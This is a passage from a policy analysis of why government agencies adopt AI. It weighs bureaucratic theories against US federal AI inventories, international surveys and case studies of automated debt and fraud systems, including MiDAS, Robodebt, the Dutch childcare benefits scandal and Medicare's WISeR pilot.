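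Political leaders can also reduce an agency's capacity. The Trump administration's job cuts in early 2025 fell heavily on probationary staff, who have less protection from dismissal. Many AI specialists were recent hires. Brookings could not say how many left, but the IRS was among the agencies that lost AI staff. An agency in that position may be willing to adopt AI but unable to for political reasons.

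The best evidence of whether a lack of capacity was holding an agency back is what the agency does once it has more money and staff. If capacity was the obstacle, its pilots should move into use within a year or two. If the agency finds new reasons for delay, or assigns its new specialists to review other people's purchases, something else was in the way. Pahlka thinks many of the chief AI officers whom agencies appointed under the 2023 order became one more approval step for projects.

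Some agencies turn resources down. In a review of Wilson's book, a policy consultant who writes as davekasten notes that the FBI was reluctant to take money for drug investigations and that the Agriculture Department tried to give up the food stamp program, which made up two-thirds of its budget. Wilson argued that the work did not fit how these agencies saw their mission. Neither Niskanen's original theory nor a shortage of money easily explains such refusals.

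An agency's reasons for not using AI are also easier to identify when it uses AI for some tasks than when it uses none. If a benefits office has built a fraud model but never looks for claimants it has underpaid, a lack of capacity is a poor explanation.

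## Which agencies have adopted AI

The four views lead to different predictions about which types of agency will use AI most, and for what. The theories of Niskanen, Dunleavy and Wilson predate today's AI tools, so the predictions in the table below are inferences from them. The column on politicians is based on the Trump administration's priorities in 2025.

| Type of agency | Budgets and staff | Officials' position | Politicians decide | Capacity |
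|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Fraud detection, but no software that replaces caseworkers | Fraud detection and automated casework, but little to find unclaimed benefits | Mainly fraud detection | Routine payments first, where old computer systems allow |
| Tax | Audit selection, because it raises revenue | Tools for monitoring taxpayers and staff | Depends on how much leaders want enforcement | Early use, because past audits provide good data |
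| Policing and immigration | Tools that produce more cases and justify more posts | Early and heavy use | Fastest growth, because of the deportation drive | Late use, because results are hard to measure |
| Health | Tools that expand services | Tools for managers before tools for patients | Tools that carry out current orders | Early use for scans and records |
| Small regulators | Early use where money is tight | Tools that help specialists to watch firms | Some use everywhere, because the orders cover all agencies | Late use, for lack of money and experts |

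Police and small regulators provide the clearest tests, because the capacity view's predictions for them differ from those of the other views. For benefits and tax agencies the predictions overlap, so a list of tools does little to show which view is right unless it also includes how each tool affects revenue and staff posts.

### Large agencies and small ones

In 2020 David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues published the first broad survey of AI in American federal agencies. They found 157 uses in 64 of the 142 agencies they examined, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026). Engstrom's team counted many bureaus within departments separately, so their 64 agencies are not comparable with the 41 that Brookings counts in the 2025 inventory.

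The 13 large agencies, with more than 15,000 employees each, reported 76 per cent of the 2025 use cases, up from 69 per cent in 2024. Large agencies reported an average of 211 uses each, up from 114 in 2024. Midsize agencies (1,000 to 14,999 employees) averaged 48, up from 32, and small agencies averaged five, up from four.

Some of the large agencies' lead comes from NASA, which added 407 entries after a change in reporting. Without those entries, large agencies would average about 180 and make up about 73 per cent of the total, still far ahead of the small agencies.

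No small agencies appeared in the 2023 inventory, but 11 reported in 2025, with 60 uses of AI between them. Nine agencies of various sizes reported for the first time that year.

### Totals and headcounts

For some departments, Brookings also gives the number of AI uses that serve the department's main purposes and their share of its total. Justice has 170 law enforcement uses, which make up 54 per cent of its total, so it has about 315 uses altogether (170 ÷ 0.54). The table repeats this calculation for three other departments and divides each total by the department's civilian staff in January 2026, from GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026).

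| Department | Uses for its main purpose | Derived total | Staff | Uses per 10,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 166 for health (45%) | 369 | 445,256 | 8.3 |
| Justice | 170 for law enforcement (54%) | 315 | 107,066 | 29.4 |
| Homeland Security | 86 for law enforcement (36%) | 239 | 229,342 | 10.4 |
| Social Security | 17 for benefits and services (52%) | 33 | 49,988 | 6.6 |

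The derived totals are very close to the official ones. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the government's file, lists 367, 314, 238 and 33.

Adjusting for staff size changes the ranking. Veterans Affairs has the longest list of the four but also the most staff, and it falls from first to third. Justice moves into first, with about three and a half times the per-employee rate of Veterans Affairs. Social Security is last on both measures. The order is the same using headcounts from December 2024, before most of the administration's job cuts.

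Other agencies have much higher rates than these four. Health and Human Services has about 60 uses per 10,000 staff, the Department of Energy about 270 and NASA about 300. The 11 small agencies have 60 uses and fewer than 11,000 employees in total, which is at least 55 uses per 10,000, well above the rate at Justice.

The total number of AI systems favours large agencies with many different functions. The number per employee favours small agencies, because one model can sort disability claims for an agency of 5,000 people or of 50,000. Both figures can also be high for a research agency that lists dozens of models, each serving one team of scientists.

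Another option is to count only the uses that agencies label high-impact. Justice has 114 of these, or about 11 per 10,000 staff. Veterans Affairs has 215, or about five per 10,000, and Homeland Security and Social Security each have about two per 10,000. Health and Human Services has the longest list of AI uses but reports only two as high-impact. Of the other four, Justice ranks first whenever we divide by headcount, and Social Security ranks last on every measure.

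### A chatbot and a risk score each count as one

Social Security's list of AI uses is short, but some of them are consequential. Its Quick Disability Determinations model identifies claims that are very likely to succeed, so that staff can approve them quickly. Two other models look for probable mistakes in staff decisions, one among approvals and the other among refusals. Each of these models counts as one use, as does each of the 102 entries that GovExec found running on a version of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant.

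Much of the government's office AI does not appear in the total, because agencies report common commercial tools in a separate file. Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies named Copilot in that file. The share of agencies that use commercial AI to summarise long reports rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 87 per cent in 2025. Part of this rise is probably due to the new format, which lets an agency answer yes once for all its staff.

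Some of the Justice Department's software appears more than once. Two of its bureaus listed Thomson Reuters CLEAR, a database for investigators, as separate uses. PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, has two entries in 2025, one from the Bureau of Prisons and one from another Justice office. Such duplicates are unlikely to explain the department's high rate, because it would have to lose about 200 of its 315 entries to fall to Homeland Security's rate.

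Many entries also describe plans. By AI Analytics' count, agencies reported 1,040 uses as deployed, 440 as pilots and 1,479 as in preparation. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) contrasts official lists like this one with evidence of what officials do in their daily work, though it accepts that official records are more detailed and reliable.

In the inventory, agencies labelled 758 uses as science, 424 as administration, 394 as information technology, 285 as law enforcement, 272 as health and 56 as benefits processing, while several hundred entries have no clear topic. Justice and Homeland Security account for 256 of the 285 law enforcement uses. The labels do not show whether a benefits tool pays people faster or looks for fraud, which we would most need to know to test the first two views.

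### American states and cities

No inventory of AI use covers all American states and cities. The nearest substitute is a survey of 3,362 public workers in ten countries, which Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues carried out in March 2025 and reported in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026). Of the 950 American respondents, about 45 per cent worked for state governments and 33 per cent for local ones. The researchers asked whether each respondent's organisation had adopted any kind of AI.

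| Field of work | United States | Britain | Seven EU countries | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic and financial management | 33% | 53% | 28% | 54% |
| Health | 38% | 33% | 12% | 59% |
| Public safety and security | 27% | 37% | 19% | 29% |
| Social welfare and housing | 20% | 43% | 10% | 64% |
| All fields | 32% | 36% | 19% | Just over 50% |

Public safety does not lead in any column, although law enforcement is prominent in the American federal inventory. The inventory lists individual uses of AI, whereas a police force with one chatbot and a force with 50 surveillance tools would both answer yes to the survey. Federal agencies also do different police work from the city forces that employ most American officers.

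Welfare organisations rank last in the United States and second in Britain, ahead of health and public safety. The American figure comes from only about 40 people and the British one from about 110. A gap of 23 points is larger than chance would usually produce in groups of that size, but the samples were not random. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online panel whose members may be unusually keen on technology, and they warn that the results do not represent each country's public workforce.

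Staff have also adopted AI faster than their employers. In the United States, 70 per cent of respondents had used generative AI at work, while 32 per cent said their organisation had adopted AI. The four views mostly concern what agencies decide to do, so they do little to explain why a caseworker might use ChatGPT without asking anyone.

### Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the EU

In Britain, 37 per cent of the bodies that responded to a survey for the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) had deployed AI, with 74 uses between them. Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* (2026) reports another survey in which all 30 departments used AI in 2026, up from 81 per cent a year earlier. Only 30 per cent of the departments had told staff in general to use it. This survey deserves less weight because a public relations firm appears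 to have run it.

Britain also publishes records of individual tools under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central government in 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI* counts 125 records, while Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* counts 136 from 73 public bodies. The British records cover only tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public, as the minister Ian Murray explained in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). They are therefore more comparable to the 445 high-impact American uses than to all 3,611 American entries, though the definitions still differ.

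DWP and the science and technology department have published the most British records. Social Security does similar benefits work to DWP but has one of the shorter lists among large American agencies. DWP's ministers have promised billions in savings on fraud and error, which may explain some of the difference, and DWP may also report more thoroughly than other departments. The science department runs the standard for these records, so it has a good reason to set an example.

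Canada released its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025. It lists 409 systems from 42 of the more than 200 federal bodies. Most come from a few organisations, including Statistics Canada, the National Research Council and the employment and benefits department. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86 per cent of the systems are used for internal work. The register also includes enforcement tools, such as the border agency's systems for scoring packages for risk and for flagging high-risk travellers and goods. The flagging system draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register.

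In New Zealand, the Government Digital Delivery Agency's latest *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* counts 545 uses in 59 organisations, twice as many uses as in the previous survey. The social, justice, central government, health and finance sectors reported the most. Respondents named staff skills, cost and security as the most common barriers.

EU data cannot be used to rank countries by their use of AI. The Joint Research Centre (2023), the European Commission's research service, collected 686 cases from national lists, news articles and a survey, and warned that they were not representative and could not be used to compare countries. The Commission now has a database of more than 1,600 cases. Countries with active journalists or well-kept national lists will contribute more cases to such collections, even if their agencies use no more AI than those elsewhere.

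### Facial recognition in China

Purchases are better evidence of commitment than lists, because they cost money. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used Chinese procurement records to study why local governments buy facial recognition. It matched 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. According to MIT News, the incidents came from a database of news reports.

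Unrest in an area led local bodies, such as city police departments, to buy more facial recognition technology, which then reduced later unrest. The firms that sold it also later improved their products, so political demand helped create better tools for later buyers.

This study improves on the inventories by following places over time and linking each purchase to an earlier event. Buyers responded to a threat to those in power, which supports both the view that officials adopt what strengthens their position and the view that politicians decide what is adopted. The study cannot separate these views, because city police and local leaders both want order and the contracts do not record who asked for the cameras. The result also comes from an authoritarian state, whereas an American police chief who wanted the same technology would face courts, an elected council and a critical press.

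### How the predictions did

The view that agencies protect budgets and staff gets some support from the agencies that lost people in 2025. Niskanen expected agencies under financial pressure to look hardest for savings, whereas the capacity view expects comfortable agencies to lead. Comparing the 2025 inventory with the 2024 counts from GAO gives a rough test:

- Health and Human Services lost 20 per cent of its staff and reported 65 per cent more uses.
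- Veterans Affairs lost 7 per cent and reported 60 per cent more.
- Homeland Security lost 1 per cent and reported 30 per cent more.
- The State Department lost 13 per cent but reported only 18 per cent more, which does not fit.
- Energy lost 29 per cent and reported 330 per cent more, but its total had gone from 178 to 79 the year before, and FedScoop links its earlier swings partly to uncertainty about which research to include.

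About two-thirds of the year's departures came in the second half, when many of these tools must already have been under way. Staff cuts are also an imperfect measure of tight budgets. The evidence slightly favours Niskanen's view. Its central claim, that agencies refuse tools that eliminate posts, remains untested because agencies do not report the tools they turned down or the jobs that a tool replaced.

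The view that officials adopt what strengthens their position fits the evidence on policing. Agencies list five times as many uses of AI for law enforcement as for benefits processing, and they label 130 of the 285 law enforcement uses as high-impact, compared with one in eight across the whole inventory. The view fits other areas less well. Science, administration and IT are the largest categories, much as routine administration dominated in the American cities that Kraemer and Kling studied. Social Security's use of AI to find wrongly refused claims also helps people with little power, although it does nothing for those who never applied.

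Dunleavy's version of this view implies that agencies that pay out money will automate casework more willingly than agencies that deliver services themselves, yet Social Security has the lowest rate of the four departments in the headcount table. However, the theory is about how much work a tool takes over, and one large claims system could take over more work than 50 small tools at Justice. Testing the theory would require knowing how many cases each tool handles.

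Some of the newest tools reflect politicians' priorities. FedScoop reports that several agencies within Health and Human Services use AI to check compliance with presidential orders. One of these agencies, the Administration for Children and Families, has two tools for finding job descriptions and grants that conflict with the orders against diversity programmes. An agency that was mainly protecting its budget would have little reason to build software to identify which of its own grants to cut.

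The prediction about immigration has weaker support. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Homeland Security turned increasingly to advanced technology as deportations rose. Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026) found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the department's deportation agency, grew its workforce by 36 per cent in 2025, while most of the government shrank. But the department's list of AI uses grew more slowly that year than those of Veterans Affairs and Health and Human Services. Its biggest jump, from 41 uses to 183, came between 2023 and 2024, under President Biden. There could still have been a political push in 2025 that the inventory does not show, because an agency that uses one facial recognition system ten times as often still reports one use.

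Capacity best explains the differences between large and small agencies. Both were subject to the same orders, but the small ones reported five uses on average. NASA and the Department of Energy, which employ many scientists, have the highest rates, though research projects inflate those rates. The prediction that policing would adopt AI late was clearly wrong for the Department of Justice. Difficulty in measuring results may matter less when a tool searches records or matches faces, because an investigator can check each match.

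The loss of skilled staff also fits poorly with the capacity view. The federal government lost almost 14,000 information technology managers in 2025, by Pew's count, while its reported uses of AI rose by 69 per cent. Ready-made tools may have made up for some of those losses, since an agency needs fewer specialists to buy a chatbot than to build a model. Generative AI accounted for 109 of the 114 uses that Health and Human Services added between 2023 and 2024, but only 26 of the 189 that Veterans Affairs added. A more direct test of the capacity view would be to compare how many of the 1,479 uses still in preparation reach full use in agencies that kept their technical staff and in agencies that lost them.

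## Automated decisions that brought in money or savings

Official lists of AI uses leave out who gains from each tool. That information usually becomes public only when a system fails so badly that auditors, judges or a public inquiry obtain the emails and accounts. This happened in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, where agencies used software to decide who might owe the state money. The United States has since begun a pilot that pays contractors a share of the medical spending they prevent, and a lawsuit has already made some of its records public.

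An agency that puts its own finances first is likely to keep a faulty system for as long as it makes or saves money, even after being warned about the faults. How long an agency keeps the system after a warning is therefore better evidence of this motive than the decision to adopt it, which could have been an honest mistake. However, inquiries mostly look into disasters, so these cases cannot show how often money leads agencies to keep faulty systems.

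### Michigan's fraud penalties

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud. The software compared claimants' reports with their employers'. When the reports did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant did not reply, MiDAS could record the case as fraud without staff review.

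Many of the mismatches arose because employers report wages by the quarter, but benefits depend on what a person earns each week. If someone earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter, the employer reports $6,500. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so the claimant appears to have worked the whole quarter.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). When the state rechecked more than 20,000 that the computer had decided alone, it found 93 per cent of them wrong. Staff had played some part in roughly 28,000 others. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454 of these, or 47.5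 per cent, a much lower error rate than for the computer's decisions alone. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged the person's wages.

Appeal results were an earlier sign of the problem. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that a state audit in February 2016 found that appeals had upheld fraud in only 8 per cent of cases. That figure alone would exaggerate the problem, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified those it accused, so many of them could not appeal in time.

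Michigan law at the time allowed a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, so a claimant could owe $20,000 on an alleged overpayment of $4,000. The $4,000 belonged to the trust fund that pays benefits, while most of the penalty went into a state contingent fund that helped pay for running the agency. In Niskanen's model an agency has to persuade its sponsor to pay, but this agency had a source of income that grew with the number of people it accused.

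An agency that cared only about income would also have pursued employers who had not paid their contributions, but Michigan's did this badly. An audit reported by the Associated Press (2017) found that the agency had not fully acted on calls to sue more of them, and that it had filed claims against employers' property in counties where they owned none. Perhaps accusing claimants was cheaper, since MiDAS could do it without staff or the lawyers needed to sue employers, but filing claims in the wrong counties looks more like incompetence than greed.

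The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, about four months after claimants and a trade union sued it in federal court. The automatic decisions had run for 22 months. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate claim for damages. The agency was still using the software, MiDAS, in December 2023, when it promised again to replace the system, which it called "antiquated", according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023). It had stopped earning automatic penalties from MiDAS years earlier, so it more likely kept the system because large IT systems are difficult to replace than because of the penalty income.

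### Robodebt

Australia made the same mistake with annual figures. The scheme later known as Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, took each person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. Where the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that the report was right. Anyone who did not received a demand for repayment, often with a 10 per cent penalty. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes these steps in its investigation of six people involved.

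A hypothetical casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the second half. In simplified form, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Fortnights 14 to 26 | What happened | What Robodebt assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
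| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The worker reported truthfully every fortnight and owes nothing, but receives a bill for A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty. To disprove it, the worker might need payslips from several years earlier, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation), an expert who reported to the later public inquiry notes that students were especially exposed because the tax and academic years do not coincide.

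The department had used tax records before, but staff normally checked with the employer or the claimant before raising a debt. In 2013–14, tax data produced mismatches for 260,000 people, and staff could review about 30,000 of the highest-risk cases a year. Without the staff check, the department could pursue 866,857 past cases and expected to save about A$1 billion over four years, or roughly A$1,150 a case. An internal planning paper from December 2014 recorded that averaging raised the debts by 13.06 per cent, so officials knew that the method affected how much people would owe, whether or not they understood why.

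Social Services, the department in charge of benefits policy, spotted the legal problem before the scheme began. On 7 November 2014 one of its officials wrote that the law required the government to assess earnings fortnight by fortnight, and doubted that anyone could defend debts based on averaged earnings in court. On 18 December its lawyers advised that such debts might not be consistent with the legislation. Nobody told Human Services about these concerns before Christmas.

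By February 2015 Human Services was itself advising the Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need a change in the law. But the proposal that the cabinet's budget committee approved on 25 March mentioned neither averaging nor new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager responsible for payment integrity, had deliberately misled Social Services by telling its staff that the scheme would not use averaging. It also found that in 2017 Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. It judged the admissible evidence too weak to refer either for prosecution.

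The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law, and it continued for more than two years. Claimants then challenged their debts in the Federal Court, and in September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the scheme were unlawful. In November the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone, five years after the first written warning.

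Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The government repaid the money and cancelled the remaining debts. A 2021 settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found that the scheme had been flawed from the start, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The scheme was supposed to save A$1 billion but ended up costing the treasury hundreds of millions, and the people behind it had reported the savings long before those costs came due.

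### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and settled the amount later. From the early 2010s a self-learning model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The model's factors included whether the applicant was a Dutch national. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Dutch public bodies now describe many of their models in a public algorithm register.

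The model selected people for investigation, and the tax authority then applied a harsh reading of the law to them. If childcare cost €12,000 and the state advanced €10,000, the parent had to pay the remaining €2,000. A parent who could prove payment of only €1,700 had proved 97.5 per cent of the cost, so a proportional rule would have reduced the benefit by 2.5 per cent and reclaimed €250. For years the tax authority instead demanded the whole €10,000, and the highest administrative court upheld this practice until October 2019.

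The first of two Dutch parliamentary inquiries reported in 2020 on what had happened to the parents, and the government resigned over its findings in January 2021. The second examined fraud policy across social security and benefits from 1992 to 2021 to find out why this had happened. According to the official English summary of its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), governments had ordered large cuts without deciding where they should fall. Agencies responded with "business cases", which had to justify fraud work by the money it would recover. The committee concluded that these recoveries were an incentive to look for more fraud "even where none existed".

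A business case also gives an agency a reason to keep a harsh rule. If a fraud team promises to recover €25 million, it can reach that target with 2,500 families under a rule that recovers €10,000 from each. If a fairer rule recovers only €250 per family, the team needs 100,000 families, which is probably more than it could ever investigate. Even honest staff therefore have a reason not to propose the fairer rule, because they would probably miss their target.

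The committee put only part of the blame on money and the tax authority. It also found that members of parliament and journalists had pushed for tough fraud policy, that the legislature had passed poor laws and left them uncorrected, and that judges had known how devastating the results were. These findings fit poorly with the idea of an agency pursuing its own interests against its sponsor's wishes, because the sponsor often wanted the same thing.

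### Medicare's AI pilot

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Under traditional Medicare, doctors have rarely needed approval before treating a patient. Since 1 January 2026, a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) has changed that in six states for treatments such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before payment. Six technology companies carry out the reviews with the help of AI.

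The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, gave its reasons for piloting advance approval of some treatments in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). By one estimate, a quarter of American health spending is waste. Advisers to Congress estimated that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on treatments of little value in 2022. CMS also argued that advance approval had worked before. After Medicare introduced it for certain outpatient services, half-yearly spending on five of them fell by almost a third between late 2019 and late 2023, to $35 million. An evaluation of advance approval for routine ambulance journeys found no rise in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. Abe Sutton, who heads the CMS centre running the pilot, is quoted in Becker's Hospital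 Review's *CMS to add prior authorization for traditional Medicare services* as saying that low-value treatment can also hurt patients.

Critics object more to how the companies are paid than to the reviews themselves. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that Medicare's ordinary contractors are paid according to what their reviews cost. A WISeR company instead receives a share of the spending it prevents. That share can be as high as 20 per cent, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

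For a treatment that normally costs Medicare $1,000, a company on the top rate would earn about $200 for a refusal, leaving aside a discount that CMS also applies, and nothing for an approval. CMS lowers the payment for slow or inaccurate work, but only by 5 to 10 per cent, according to agency records that EFF obtained through a lawsuit. A company with the worst score would still earn $180. If one wrongful refusal in ten were overturned on appeal and earned nothing, the average would be $162. On these figures, the company earns more by refusing a doubtful request than by approving it.

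CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists safeguards against careless refusals. A clinician must confirm every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company bears the cost of each new review but can earn only one payment per patient for a given treatment. CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or end a contract. These rules make careless refusals more expensive for the company, but how much more depends on how many patients and doctors persist, and people in pain may give up.

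The companies have behaved differently so far. Two of them refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix, which covers Washington state, refused more than it approved. Innovaccer, the Ohio company, told CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until it was, which would have earned it nothing. In Texas, 62 per cent of requests were approved at first and 84 per cent after human review, compared with 92 per cent in private alternatives to traditional Medicare, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). That comparison is weak evidence of unfair refusals, because CMS chose the WISeR treatments on suspicion of waste.

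Researchers who compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country found that the pilot reduced treatment. In the first six months, patients had 15 per cent fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other targeted treatments, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) notes that the records were not limited to Medicare patients, so the fall among Medicare patients alone may have been steeper. The researchers could not tell whether the care patients did not receive was wasteful or necessary.

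Some of the fall may be due to delay. The fall was largest in the first three months, when the companies were struggling to answer requests at all. In February CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three days. It told the Arizona company that doctors and patients had received no letters. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, found that CMS had sent such warnings to four of the six companies by the end of March.

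Each unanswered request postponed a payment, so an agency interested only in savings could have let the backlogs grow. CMS instead set deadlines and threatened to withhold payment from the Ohio company. But it had refused to postpone the launch after that company warned it about the software. In May GAO ruled that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot, while a Republican-led House committee voted to cut off its funding. The pilot is still running, but the temporary law that keeps it going expires on 11 December 2026.

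Medicare's largest saving on these treatments probably needed no AI. On the day WISeR began, CMS set a flat price for skin substitutes, which it expected to save nearly $20 billion a year, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, KFF expected the pilot's own effect to be modest in its first year. The hope of saving money is enough to explain the price cut, but the pilot may owe more to the administration's enthusiasm for private technology, or to a wish to test a method that CMS could later apply to costlier care. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment and MRI scans among the possible additions.

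### Harm without profit

If money were the main reason agencies keep faulty systems, they should quickly drop the ones that bring in nothing. This happened in England in August 2020, when exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic and the exam regulator used a statistical model to set school leavers' grades. The model lowered nearly 40 per cent of the grades teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned the results four days after publishing them.

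Other systems lasted for years without such income. From 2015 the British Home Office graded visa applicants by risk with software that considered their nationality. The software saved staff time but collected no debts, and officials dropped it in 2020 only when campaigners took them to court. Canada's federal government moved its payroll to a system called Phoenix in 2016, and the system paid tens of thousands of public servants too much, too little or nothing. Correcting the errors cost far more than the government had hoped to save, but Phoenix stayed in use because there was no working replacement.

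The exam model affected hundreds of thousands of families, in every constituency, and they could all see the result on the same morning. Foreign visa applicants, by contrast, have no vote, and benefit claimants receive their letters one at a time. People who owe money to a benefits agency also tend to be poor, so it is hard to separate the effect of the agency's gain from the effect of their weakness. Canadian public servants had strong unions but still had to put up with Phoenix, which suggests that complaints achieve little when an agency has no replacement for the old system.

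Agencies sometimes correct a system that brings in revenue. In January 2023 researchers reported that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at several times the rate of others, largely because of its postal audits of Earned Income Tax Credit claims. In May the IRS commissioner accepted that the pattern was probably real, and by September the agency had promised to cut those audits substantially. The IRS took less than a year to respond, while Australia took five. But postal audits recover small sums, and Congress had just given the IRS extra money to pursue wealthy taxpayers, so the correction cost the agency little. None of the cases here involves an agency that gave up a large and reliable source of income before a court forced it to, which would be a better test.

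### Ministers or officials

In all four cases of automated savings, ministers or legislators wanted the money as well as the agency. To separate their wishes from the agency's, a researcher needs documents that show who first proposed the system, who would keep the money, and what the politicians knew when they agreed. Robodebt has the fullest set of these documents.

The idea came from officials. *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, in the Law Society Journal, reports that Human Services described its essential features in an internal minute of June 2014, six months before Morrison became Minister for Social Services. Two emails from October and November 2014 show what some officials hoped to gain. When a colleague sent the department's figures to Social Services, Withnell complained that "now we have given away control of it!" In the second, he suggested keeping the savings available for Human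 Services "to use as an offset", meaning to set against the cost of its own new spending plans. The first email fits the view that officials guard their position, and the second is close to Niskanen's account of budgets.

The urgency came from ministers. On 30 December 2014, a week into the job, Morrison met the head of Human Services, and his request for ways to protect the welfare budget turned an old draft into a measure for the next budget. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, wrote in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) that she was dismayed at how far public servants had gone "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". According to the Australian Government's *Government Response*, the Turnbull government then expanded the scheme and the Morrison government defended it "until the last minute".

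The Royal Commission found that Morrison had understood from the February minute that new legislation was needed, and had done nothing when the cabinet proposal left this out. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded instead that he had reasonably relied on his officials. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio alone, and ministers on the budget committee mostly read summaries. Officials who gave evidence on the point said he had never asked them to avoid legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was considering a narrower question, whether anyone had acted corruptly, so a minister could pass its test and still have been careless. It also put much of the blame for the pressure on staff on a deputy secretary who held them to unrealistic deadlines and early cost estimates.

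There is less documentation for the other cases, but some of it is public. Michigan's legislators set the penalty by statute and let the agency benefit from it, so they created the incentive, even if the agency took full advantage of it. In the Netherlands, the inquiry traced the pressure to cabinet budget cuts and the business cases to the agencies' response. CMS itself published the payment formula for WISeR, and the records released so far mostly concern the companies' performance. An instruction from the health secretary or the White House to pay contractors out of savings would suggest that the incentive came from politicians, while a proposal from CMS staff that predated the administration would suggest that it came from the agency.

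## How staff, unions and departments resist new systems

Claimants had little power to stop the systems in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, but staff and departments have more, and they rarely need to refuse a new system openly. They can prolong its trial, withhold data from it or carry on working as before. There can be good reasons for each of these, so outsiders often cannot tell whether officials are protecting themselves or responding sensibly to a bad tool.

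| Form of resistance | What outsiders see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Endless pilots | Trials that lead to more trials | The tool does not work well enough |
| Withheld data | Gaps in a shared system | Privacy law forbids sharing, or nobody has time to send the records |
| Ignored recommendations | Decisions that rarely match the tool's advice | The advice is poor |
| Altered inputs | Almost nothing, because the records look complete | Staff are fitting an unusual case into a rigid form |
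| Legal objections | Delay while lawyers write opinions | The system is unlawful |
| Bargaining over jobs | Disputes, strikes or guarantees of posts | Staff have noticed faults that managers missed |
| Adoption in name only | An entry in an inventory, but few users | Money for training ran out |

Some objections that look like obstruction are right. Officials doubted in 2014 that Robodebt was lawful, and if they had managed to delay it, they would have spared hundreds of thousands of people a false debt.

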